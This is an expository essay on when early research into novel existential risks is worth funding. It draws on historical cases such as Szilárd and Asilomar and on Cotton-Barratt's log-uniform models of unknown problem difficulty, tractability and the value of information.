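# The value of early research into new existential risks of unknown difficulty

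## What early research into a new existential risk is

Early research into a new existential risk begins with a decision made on very little evidence. Someone describes a danger that has never occurred, which might kill everyone or might rest on a mistake in the physics. A scientist must decide whether to spend several years studying it, and a funder whether to pay for that work, before anyone knows whether the danger is real, how hard it would be to prevent, or which questions about it matter. If they wait, the danger may become easier to study as it gets closer, or it may arrive before anyone has studied it.

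GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes one funder's early research into a new existential risk. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for effective uses of charitable money, had discussed artificial intelligence (AI) informally for several years. When it asked who else was working on the risks, it found a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for research grants, two institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, and a few other small organisations. GiveWell could not tell from these budgets whether the field was small because people had overlooked something important or because there was nothing in it to find.

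### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney describe the non-extinction cases as irreversible outcomes about as bad as extinction. Irreversibility is the more important condition. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed few people.

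A *novel risk* is a risk with no past occurrences from which to estimate its frequency or severity. Asteroid impact is existential but not novel, since craters record how often large bodies strike the Earth. Nuclear war was novel in 1945. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes two consequences of novelty. Every estimate of the risk's probability is partly speculation because there are no historical frequencies to base it on, and people can't count on learning to handle the danger by trial and error. The loss of trial and error is the more awkward problem, since engineers made aircraft safe largely by studying the ones that crashed.

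Novel risks differ from "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) gives the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2008 recession as examples, but pandemics and recessions had happened many times before, so neither was novel in this sense. A novel risk also can't surprise everyone once somebody has named it. A single technology can pose both familiar and novel risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI ranging from familiar present-day harms to unprecedented catastrophes. The experts could draw on past cases to rate the familiar harms, but had to rely mostly on argument for the catastrophes.

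*Deep uncertainty* is a state in which people cannot agree on or justify the probabilities of different outcomes, or even which outcomes are possible. A roulette player does not face deep uncertainty, because the possible outcomes and their odds are known. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the date at which AI will transform the world as an example of deep uncertainty. He argues that nobody should be sure of the date because there is too little evidence to pin it down.

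*Early research* is research done before the hazard exists, or before a field has formed around it. For example, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and foresaw its use in explosives. This was four years before the discovery of fission, on which every atomic bomb depends.

The *difficulty* of a problem is the total effort needed to solve it, which nobody knows in advance. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt models this as a threshold, D. The problem is completely solved once people have spent D resources on it, and not solved at all before then. He contrasts giving every child a laptop, which is hard but whose cost an accountant could estimate, with building an economical fusion reactor, whose cost nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough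 test for this second kind of uncertainty is that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of one's belief about D. Beliefs that meet this test must spread over more than a thousandfold range, since three adjacent tenfold ranges can hold at most 90% of the total.

Cotton-Barratt grants that the threshold is a simplification, because resources differ in quality and luck plays a part. It also leaves out partial success, and half a solution may well remove half the harm. The threshold is more accurate for the worst dangers, because a partial solution may only delay the disaster. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of a 1975 meeting on the safety of gene-splicing, Katja Grace (2015) imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. Those precautions would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach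 ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation.

A funder cannot tell how difficult a problem is from how high the stakes are. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute assumed a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe over a century, a figure from participants at a 2008 conference on global risks, and supposed that it would wipe out a tenth of the value of civilisation. They put the present value of all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion and concluded that insurance against the danger would be worth at least $200 billion a year. That figure is the value of removing the danger altogether. What the next million dollars of research would achieve depends on the problem's difficulty, D, and the formal models of expected return start from the spread of people's beliefs about D.

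### Three questions about any risk

Cotton-Barratt also warns that when a problem breaks into parts, one part may account for nearly all of the difficulty. For existential risks, it helps to separate three questions. The *hazard question* is whether the danger is real and how large it is. The *solution question* is whether a technical way to prevent the harm exists and what it costs. The *coordination question* is whether the people who must act, or refrain from acting, will do so.

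A risk can be easy to deal with in one respect and hard in another. In July 1974 a committee of biologists called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Grace found that everyone observed the pause, although some scientists disagreed with it. The biologists coordinated easily but had no clear basis for judging the hazard. Physicists had tried something similar in 1939 and 1940, when Szilárd persuaded colleagues not to publish sensitive results. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's separate study of Szilárd, attributes the end of that effort largely to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers then began weapons programmes. The physics of the hazard was becoming clearer by the month, but coordination was hard because a single refusal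 was enough to defeat the secrecy.

There are general reasons to expect coordination to be difficult. The Future of Humanity Institute's brief points out that safety from a global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little of it. The costs of regulation fall on a few industries that can lobby against it, many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, and for some dangers one country that refuses to comply could cause severe problems for the rest. The answers to the three questions also affect each other. A good answer to the solution question can make coordination much easier, because few people have a reason to refuse a safe substitute that costs almost nothing.

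### The map of open problems

Researchers who take up a risk have in mind a list of questions they must answer. This list, with the order of the questions and the links between them, is the *map of open problems*. Early researchers can't inherit a map as researchers in an established field do, so they have to draw one, and they tend to borrow from the most closely related discipline.

The philosopher Adrian Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, gives a reason to distrust such borrowing. He calls a search "cold" if it works methodically through ideas close to what researchers already believe, and "hot" if it leaps to distant ones. He argues that the social organisation of science encourages cold searches, but that existential risks call for hot ones because they are unprecedented, complex and improbable. If he is right, early research will portray a new risk as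 too similar to an old one. However, he bases his case on a description of scientific incentives and does not count what early researchers missed.

A map can change in five ways:

- Researchers close a question by answering it.
- They split a question that turns out to contain several. The biologists who met at Asilomar, in California, in 1975 had to decide whether and how work on recombinant DNA could go on. They recommended four categories of precaution for different experiments, and a further class of experiments to defer.
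- They add a question that was not on the list. After the discovery of fission, physicists needed to know how many neutrons each fission gives off.
- They drop a question, either because some other answer has made it pointless or with no answer at all. The Asilomar organisers deliberately left military uses off the agenda, which settled nothing about them.
- They move a question up the order. Whether Germany might build an atomic bomb was an idle matter in 1934; by 1939 Szilárd and Einstein thought it urgent enough for a letter to President Roosevelt.

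Cotton-Barratt's warning implies that the number of closed questions is a poor measure of progress. A team may close ten easy questions in a year and leave the hard one untouched. Discovering the hard question may be worth more than those ten answers, even if the team that discovers it closes none and its field appears to have gone backwards.

### Where the inquiry came from

People have long worried about particular technological dangers, but researchers developed the general question of when such worries deserve research in a handful of papers from 2014 and 2015, several of them from the Future of Humanity Institute. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord used the term *nearsightedness* for the difficulty of seeing what will help against a more distant threat. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the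 same research done later, but he allowed that some early work might be needed to learn whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to focus on. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued in favour of early work that if a danger comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each extra piece of work is worth more. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies*, argued to the British government that such risks deserve attention, in the annual report of its chief scientific adviser.

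Grace instead looked for historical precedents. While working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studied the safety of advanced AI, she had asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell which features of preparing for AI made it seem unpromising to him. Their conversation produced six, and she planned to check whether past efforts that shared them had ever succeeded. MIRI published her studies of Szilárd and of Asilomar in 2015, cautioning that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Grace helped found, then used the six features as its standard for a comparable case. Two well-known cases meet that standard to different degrees.

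| Feature of a comparable case | AI Impacts on Szilárd's patent of 1934 | Grace on the Asilomar conference of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the event is unlike earlier problems | Fairly novel | Partly novel; mutants and introduced species pose similar risks |
| Low scientific concern: eminent scientists are not very worried | Present; most physicists took little interest for at least five years | Absent; eminent biologists led the effort |
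| Complex prediction: more complicated than the basic physics of climate change | Present; the physics was speculative | Present; the argument relied on intuition and several disciplines |
| Specific solution: the response is of little use if the danger is not real | Mostly present | Mostly present; better laboratory safety was the exception |
| Low feedback: a single attempt, with few chances to learn | Probably present | Largely present; nobody can easily recall an escaped organism |
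| Early action: work starts at least fifteen years before the expected event | Plausibly present, though the bomb came after eleven years | Absent; the experiments were already on the agenda |

AI Impacts reports a suggestion that AI safety efforts have all six features, while very few successful efforts do. The shortage of successes would be discouraging if people had often tried such efforts and failed, but it is weak evidence if they have seldom tried. AI Impacts did not settle which is true and only examined how well its candidates fit the features.

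The standard is also stricter than it needs to be for judging research. Two of the features, specificity and low feedback, depend partly on how people respond to the danger, not only on the danger itself. A scientist who responds to a novel threat with widely useful basic research avoids one of Berger's worries, even though the threat is just as novel. The fifteen-year rule also excludes work done shortly before a hazard existed, which provides much of the historical evidence.

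### Six cases

Six cases meet enough of these conditions to be worth comparing, though none is a perfect match. For each case, one can ask what early research found, how the set of known open problems changed, and whether the problems nobody foresaw proved easier or harder than people expected.

Nuclear weapons are the natural starting point. Szilárd gave his warning before the decisive discovery, and fission was, by the Future of Humanity Institute's account, the first technology that could have destroyed most or all of the world's population. By contrast, the specific dangers of recombinant DNA that alarmed biologists turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", according to MIRI's summary of the Asilomar study, so that case helps show what early caution is worth when the alarm is false.

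In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that screens out ultraviolet light. Scientists confirmed the hazard, industry found substitutes, and governments agreed to use them. Ozone depletion was global and unprecedented, but it was not clearly existential, because humanity could probably have recovered from more skin cancer and damaged crops, grave as those harms are. It is still worth including because people did not answer all three questions as fully in any of the other five cases.

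Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet and ruin harvests. Scientists proposed it in the early 1980s, when nuclear weapons were nearly forty years old, which shows that experts can overlook a large question about a hazard they believe they understand. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. A group of scientists warned against creating them in 2024, before anyone could, and the outcome is still unknown. Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, began when the systems were imaginary and continued while companies built them.

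These six cases are not a random sample. Sundaram observes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the study of existential risk has had close links with scientists and their concerns since its earliest days. Researchers raised the alarm in all six cases, which biases the selection towards dangers that researchers are well placed to notice. The selection also favours famous cases. Historians can't find a warning that a few people heeded and everyone then forgot, and this must affect any tally of how often unforeseen problems turn out to be easy.

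## The return on work when difficulty is unknown

Suppose others will put 100 researcher-years into a problem before the danger arrives, and a funder can pay for ten more. If the difficulty, D, is 105 researcher-years, the extra ten mean the problem is solved in time. If D is 60 or 5,000, they don't change the outcome. The value of the grant therefore depends on how likely the funder thinks each possible value of D is.

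### A box on a logarithmic scale

Cotton-Barratt plots difficulty on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 10 to 100 researcher-years is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000. If people can't name the order of magnitude, their probability curve on this scale should be smooth, probably with one hump and certainly without a tall, narrow peak. Drawing the exact curve would take a lot of work, and most people are unsure how uncertain they are, so he replaces it with a flat line from x, the smallest effort that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the largest effort it could plausibly need. This is a *log-uniform distribution*, which gives each doubling of difficulty between x and y the same probability.

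The width of the box is ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that an effort of z is enough equals the share of the box that lies to the left of z:

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Differentiating this gives the chance that one more unit of effort adds:

marginal chance at effort z = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

The value of the next unit of work is inversely proportional to z, the amount of work already done, so it halves when z doubles. Each doubling of total work therefore adds the same amount to the chance of success, which is what people mean by logarithmic returns.

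Suppose a problem's difficulty lies somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and each of the three factors of ten in that range is equally likely to contain it. Then 100 researcher-years give a one-in-three chance of success, 1,000 give two in three, and each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Ten extra researcher-years add about 1.4 points if others will spend 100 anyway, but only about 0.14 of a point if others will spend 1,000.

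In this example, z is everything that people will have spent by the time they need the answer, which may be far more than they have spent so far. If the danger is twenty years off, a field with three researchers today and a thousand in ten years does not count as small. Work is more valuable in this model when few people will work on the problem in time, and doing it early adds no value by itself. Cotton-Barratt added timing to the analysis in later work, including his 2015 model.

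### What failure teaches

The figures of 1.4 and 0.14 describe a plan that a funder makes in advance, when others may still solve the problem without help. If 100 researcher-years have already gone by without success, the funder can rule out every difficulty below 100. Cotton-Barratt cuts off the box at z and scales up what remains, so that the chance from the next unit becomes

1 / (z × ln(y/z))

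In the example, ten more years of work have about a 2.1% chance of solving the problem if the first 100 years have failed, and about a 0.43% chance if the first 1,000 have.

He also gives a version for people who feel unable to name any bounds. Somebody with no idea of a problem's scale should hold a belief that has the same form whether effort is measured in researcher-hours or researcher-centuries, and only a power law has that property. After z units of failed effort, the belief becomes a Pareto distribution, which has a long right tail. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/z, where α sets the thickness of the tail. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had proposed this distribution for artificial general intelligence. MIRI's *New Paper* explains that they applied it to the wait until people have a clear idea of how much progress remains, not to the arrival itself.

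Both versions have the same factor of 1/z, but the other factor responds differently to continued failure. With a Pareto distribution, that factor is α, which stays constant. In the box, it is 1/ln(y/z), which rises from 0.22 after 100 fruitless years to 0.43 after 1,000 because the upper bound gets closer. Oddly, a researcher who keeps the bound fixed will therefore grow more hopeful about the next 10% of effort the longer the work fails. The Pareto distribution avoids this, but the researcher must then believe that enough effort is sure to succeed and that the answer could come at any moment. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people will find it easier to estimate an upper bound than α.

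Neither update accounts for what the failed effort went into. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who must use resources to think up each new approach. Some approaches are sound and the rest are worthless. A sound approach succeeds quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. The solver sees only that they have not yet succeeded, which may mean that the approach is worthless or that the problem is hard.

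If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of work, then drop it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, failure on one approach changes the solver's opinion of the others. In one of Wu's illustrations, half of all approaches are sound, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and sound approaches succeed at twice the rate on an easy problem. After one unit of failed work on approach A, the chance that A is sound is 20.1%. After one unit of failed work on approach B as well, that chance rises to 20.8%, because the second failure makes a hard problem more likely (59%, up from 55%), and failure on a hard problem is weaker evidence that A is unsound.

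The rise is small, but the second failure also makes a brand-new approach look less promising. Together, these effects mean that the solver should return to abandoned approaches before inventing more, and should work longer on each approach as their number grows. Wu also finds that the solver should never stop inventing approaches if a hard problem just takes longer to solve, but should stop after a finite number if "hard" means impossible. Researchers in a young field therefore have a reason to record which ideas they tried and how much work each got, because a total of researcher-years is not enough to tell a hard problem from a poor set of ideas.

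### Returns across a whole field

A risk usually contains many problems, and a funder may be paying for a whole field. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field's returns will often look logarithmic even in hindsight, once everyone knows how hard each problem was. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. For example, a field might contain ten problems that need about one researcher-year each, ten that need about ten, and ten that need about 100. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend about 10 researcher-years on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, and will get about the same benefit from each group.

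Researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to model the opposite extreme, spreading effort equally across all unsolved problems. His field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. An extra unit of effort was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns predict. The fit was worse between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, because all the effort was going to the few problems that remained. When he doubled the number of problems to 200, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, since most fields gain questions as they grow.

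The evidence for the pattern is suggestive. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who observed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially, as would happen if returns were logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has also stayed roughly level while research spending has risen sharply, though this could have other explanations.

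Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to be inaccurate at the start of a field, where returns may be higher. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under a square-root law, a hundredfold increase in researchers brings a tenfold increase in first-rate contributors, far more than under a logarithmic law. If progress also follows a square-root law, the log-uniform model understates the value of expanding a new field from ten people to a hundred. But the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress, as Cotton-Barratt says, and one study of this kind is weak evidence.

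### How much tractability can vary

Funders often compare causes by three factors: the scale of the problem, its neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and its *tractability*, or how far additional effort goes. Tractability had long been the vaguest of them. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt derived a formula for it from the log-uniform model. He considered problems that somebody will probably solve eventually, where an extra dollar only brings the solution forward. If the world spends R a year on the problem, the dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. With a benefit of B for each year gained, and a probability p of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y, the expected benefit of the dollar is roughly

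p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

Cotton-Barratt applied this to nuclear fusion. He guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time the effort has grown a hundredfold. These guesses give about $22 of benefit for each dollar. In the formula, B is the scale, 1/R is the neglectedness, and p/ln(y/z) is the tractability. Since y appears only inside a logarithm, large errors in y cause much smaller errors in the estimate. If a funder thinks the upper bound is a million times current effort when it is really ten times, they will underestimate the value of the work by a factor of only six.

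The formula suits fusion better than existential risks, because fusion power would be valuable whenever it came, while a way of preventing a catastrophe is useful only if it comes before the catastrophe. The formula also assumes that other funders won't react to the extra dollar.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Thomas Kwa, 2022) turns the point about logarithms into a rule for comparing causes. Kwa defines tractability as the share of a problem that people would expect to solve by doubling its resources, and takes 10% as a typical value. A problem ten times more tractable than that would be finished after one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for an expected 10% of the solution. Kwa thinks nearly all problems that people can solve in principle are easier than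 that. He says a thousand times the resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis. The tractability of most problems should therefore fall within a hundredfold range, which is far narrower than the range of their scales.

The worked example, with a range from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, has almost exactly Kwa's typical tractability of 10% per doubling. If success were certain in the end, his lower limit of 1% per doubling would require the box to contain a hundred doublings, making y about 10³⁰ times x. Nobody believes the range for a research problem is that wide. Anyone who thinks a problem is that intractable must think people will probably never solve it, so the disagreement is about p, and the width of the box hardly matters.

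Kwa also sees a sign of logarithmic returns in mathematics, where the number of mathematicians grows exponentially but they seem to prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year. His source, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), uses the dates of 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which had been settled. A constant rate of 1% a year, or an average wait of a century, fitted the data reasonably well. Hisano and Sornette warn that other curves fitted about as well, and that the list probably omits many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove.

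Their figures are also a problem for Kwa's reading. The number of stated conjectures grew at about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the numbers of conjectures and mathematicians grew at the same rate, the number of mathematicians per conjecture stayed about the same. Constant effort per conjecture would then produce a constant rate of proof, so the constant rate is not evidence about what happens when the effort on a single conjecture doubles.

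Some readers of Kwa's post doubted that the rule holds for very neglected fields, which is where early research takes place. One had looked into adapting to extreme heat and could not find any organisation to fund. If there are no researchers to hire, doubling a field's tiny resources may achieve almost nothing. The same reader thought that extreme neglect is a sign of some hidden obstacle. That may be so for old problems that many people have looked at and left alone, but neglect is weaker evidence of an obstacle when the danger was first described last year.

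### Wide beliefs and single estimates

Replacing a single estimate of a problem's difficulty, D, with a wide distribution can change the estimated value of extra work enormously, whereas errors about the upper bound matter little when a funder moves from one wide distribution to another. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Moorhouse 2024) describes a tempting argument for joining a cause: the world is not quite on track to solve the problem, one more push would solve it, and so the whole value of a solution depends on that push. Moorhouse grants that few people put it so baldly. The argument treats the best guess about D as certain. If the belief about D is instead log-uniform, and the effort that others will make falls within its range, the chance that an extra push makes the difference is inversely proportional to the width of that range on a logarithmic scale.

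Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that a single estimate of difficulty can also understate the value of a push. If the best guess implies that the problem will remain unsolved even with the push, the push looks worthless, but it still has some value because the problem might be easier than expected. Moorhouse agreed and said he should have mentioned this.

The table shows both effects. Every belief in it has the same midpoint, 316 researcher-years, and in both situations the funder can add 50.

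| Belief about the difficulty, in researcher-years | Chance of making the difference when others spend 300 | Chance of making the difference when others spend 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 316 | 100% | 0% |
| Between 200 and 500 | 16.8% | 0% |
| Between 100 and 1,000 | 6.7% | 17.6% |
| Between 10 and 10,000 | 2.2% | 5.9% |

When others spend 300, success seems just within reach, and every widening of the belief lowers the chance. When others spend 100, the chance starts at zero, jumps once the box is wide enough to include the efforts, and then falls as the box widens further. Moorhouse's rule holds in both columns once the box includes the efforts. The two men agree about the mathematics but disagree about which mistake a reader is more likely to be making. The bottom row should encourage a person whose best guess is that the problem is hopeless, but not one who expects to tip the balance.

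Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", which means expecting that one's own work will probably not decide the outcome, while recognising that a small chance that it will may still justify the effort. For example, 50 researcher-years of work is very worthwhile if it gives a 2.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe. His model assumes that partial progress is worthless and that the funder knows how much others will spend, but he acknowledges that both assumptions are doubtful for a new risk. Cotton-Barratt adds that extra work usually leads to a solution sooner and seldom determines whether one is ever found, except for problems with a deadline. This exception is weaker when nobody knows the deadline's date.

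Moorhouse also warns against multiplying averages. Suppose a sealed box holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 and is practically impossible, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them values an attempt at about $250. The true value is less than a dollar, because the large prize never comes with good odds. A novel risk may be similar. If the danger is severe only when there is no cheap way to prevent it, a funder who estimates severity and difficulty separately and then multiplies the estimates will overrate the work.

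### When the outcome may already be settled

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, presents a different model of unknown difficulty. Moorhouse wrote the text, Cotton-Barratt supplied the original idea and Carlo Leonardo Attubato supplied the formal model. The paper begins with the example of a campaign to get a bill through a city council. In one version, the councillors are undecided, and the campaigner gives the bill even odds. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most councillors will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what the mayor decided, so the odds are again even. Lobbying the councillors seems more worthwhile in the first version.

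In the model, the chance of success, p, is an objective fact that the campaigner doesn't know. Each unit of effort moves the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p), by the same amount, α, wherever they start. This changes p a good deal when p is near one half and very little when p is near 0 or 1. The change in p from one small unit of effort is α × p(1−p).

The campaigner must average this over everything p might be. The average of p(1−p) is the average of p minus the average of p², and the average of p² is the square of the mean plus the variance. If m stands for the mean of p, then

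expected influence = α × [m(1−m) − variance of p]

A campaigner who thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 95% has 19% of the influence of one who is sure that p is 50%, even though the mean is 50% for both. That mean makes m(1−m) equal to 0.25, and the variance of p is then subtracted. The sure campaigner's estimate has no variance, so the result stays at 0.25. The other's has a variance of 0.45², or 0.2025, which leaves 0.0475.

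The loss of four-fifths comes from an even split between 5% and 95%, which is already quite extreme. Reducing the influence to a tenth would take an even split between about 2.6% and 97.4%. Moorhouse used the model to ask how much people can do to make humanity's long-run future go very well, given that humanity survives, and his distribution cut the expected influence by about 60%. He was struck by how small this reduction was, given that his distribution made the outcome look almost completely predetermined. A factor of two or three is modest compared with the other uncertainties about a novel risk.

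### Where the models conflict

Each model holds something different fixed. Cotton-Barratt fixes the threshold D and asks how likely it is to fall within the next stretch of effort. Kwa fixes the increase in effort at a doubling, so he can compare large and small fields without asking how much effort a doubling takes. Moorhouse's 2024 model fixes everyone else's effort and varies the width of the belief about difficulty. Forethought fixes the mean chance of success and the amount, α, that a unit of effort adds to the log-odds of success.

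These choices can produce a contradiction. In the threshold model, D and the total effort determine the outcome, so the objective chance of success is always either 0 or 1. Forethought's formula then gives an expected influence of exactly zero, yet in the worked example, ten researcher-years on top of 100 added 1.4 percentage points. The results conflict because Forethought says that its formula holds only if α does not depend on p, and a sharp threshold breaks that condition. An extra unit of effort changes the outcome only if D is just out of reach, so α is not the same everywhere.

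The sharpness of the threshold makes little difference to the return on extra work. Suppose that an effort of z solves a problem of difficulty D with probability p = 1/(1+(D/z)^s), where a larger s means a sharper threshold. A sharper threshold pushes the possible values of p towards 0 and 1, which lowers the average of p(1−p), but it also raises α, which equals s/z. The two effects almost cancel. For a difficulty between 10 and 10,000 and an effort of 100, the next researcher-year adds about 0.13 of a percentage point to the chance of success if s is 1, and about 0.145 if s is 5 or the threshold is perfectly sharp.

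If a funder suspects that the outcome is nearly settled, the value of extra work depends on whether work becomes more decisive close to the threshold. Technical work often does, because the last step of a proof or the last measurement completes everything before it. Lobbying the council probably doesn't, because no lobbyist can make the difference to a mayor who decided months ago. Forethought's penalty therefore applies more to the coordination question than to the solution question, although one more good argument may also be enough to change a government's mind.

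### When returns are not logarithmic

The log-uniform model describes ignorance, but people usually know something about a problem, and sometimes they know the minimum amount of work it requires. Suppose a solution needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, plus work on a puzzle whose difficulty is log-uniform between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. The first 1,000 researcher-years can't solve the problem, but going from 1,010 to 1,100, an increase of 9%, raises the chance of success by 33 percentage points. A reader of Kwa's post gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing visible, since neither sum could pay to distribute doses to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion clearly would have. The reader added that early work on such a problem can still help by attracting the larger sums. Cotton-Barratt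 describes the reverse case, in which a slow but reliable method is sure to succeed after a known, large amount of work. Returns are then roughly logarithmic until that amount is reached, when the chance of success jumps.

Other work has roughly constant returns, with no threshold to reach and no easy gains that run out. Kwa's example is clearing a heap of rubbish from a back garden, where each extra payment removes about as much as the last. Some parts of a response to a catastrophe are similar, such as stockpiling masks. A funder of this work needs to know the price per unit more than they need a theory of difficulty.

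A problem may also be impossible. If the probability of that is 50% in the worked example, ten extra years on top of 100 raise the chance of a solution by 0.7 of a percentage point, half the earlier figure. Failure then also makes impossibility more likely. After 1,000 researcher-years without a solution, the probability that the problem is impossible rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that ten more years will solve it falls to about 0.11%, a quarter of what it would be for a problem known to be solvable. Cotton-Barratt's perpetual-motion machine is the extreme case, where p is so small that the other terms in the formula don't matter.

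Early research is hardest to justify when a problem may well have a solution but nobody knows how to begin. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on why Bell Labs did not work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity: "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack." Cotton-Barratt allows for this with a correction factor, which falls towards zero when current effort is so far short of what the problem needs that z lies outside the box, as he thinks it does for sending people to other stars. More money for direct attempts at such problems would do very little. Kwa suggests that a researcher might do better to study a neighbouring field that could one day supply a method, though he thinks this is unlikely to work. Researchers in a young field can't always tell whether it is in this position or merely at the left edge of the box, and work that settled the question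 would provide valuable information even if it brought no solution closer.

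## Finding out early, and acting now or later

A study that doesn't solve a problem can still be worth doing if its result changes what people do. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in decisions from learning something before making them. This may be most of what early research on a new risk offers, because people know so little that a single finding can reverse their plans.

### What a study is worth

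Suppose a new technology might cause a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 billion. There is a 60% chance that the danger is not real. There is a 30% chance that it is real and that a $100 billion safety programme would prevent the catastrophe. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real and that people can avoid the catastrophe only by giving up the technology, which would cost $300 billion.

A government that must decide without a study has three options. Doing nothing leaves a 40% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 400. Giving up the technology means a certain loss of 300. Running the programme costs 100 and leaves a 10% chance that the danger is of the kind the programme can't prevent, which adds an expected loss of 100. The programme is the best option, with a total expected loss of 200.

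Now suppose a study costing 5 reveals which case holds. The government then spends nothing in the first case, 100 in the second and 300 in the third. On average it pays 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 60, or 65 including the study.

A study that reveals only whether the danger is real is less useful. If the danger isn't real, the government still spends nothing. If it is real, the programme has a one in four chance of failing, so its expected cost is 350, and giving up the technology is cheaper at 300. The average cost is 0.4 × 300 = 120, or 125 including the study. The government now never runs the programme, even though that was its best choice without a study.

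A study could instead show only whether the programme would work against a real danger. The government would then run the programme if the study showed that it would work, which would happen three-quarters of the time, and give up the technology otherwise.

| What the government learns first | Expected cost of its decision | With a study costing 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | no study |
| Whether the programme would work | 150 | 155 |
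| Whether the danger is real | 120 | 125 |
| Both | 60 | 65 |

Before subtracting the cost of research, studying the hazard question alone saves 80 and studying the solution question alone saves 50. Knowing both answers saves 140, which is more than the sum of the two, so each answer is worth more to someone who has the other. The order also matters if the two studies are separate and cost 50 each. A government that studied the hazard first would need the second study only 40% of the time, and would pay 130 in all on average. If it studied the solution first, it would always need both studies and would pay 160.

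A sound study is worth nothing if its findings wouldn't change what the government does. Suppose researchers could find out whether the catastrophe would cost 800 or 1,200, with even odds. The programme is the best policy at either figure, so the government would have wasted the 5 it spent on the study. If the possible figures were 200 and 1,800, it would drop the programme at the lower one, and the study would save 20 on average before its own cost. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who argue for more research into overall strategy against existential risks, add that people must be able to get the information with a reasonable amount of effort. They think some open questions meet both conditions, such as how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse.

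Real studies are also sometimes wrong. If the full study misses one real danger in ten, the expected cost rises from 65 to 99, because the government takes no precautions against the missed danger.

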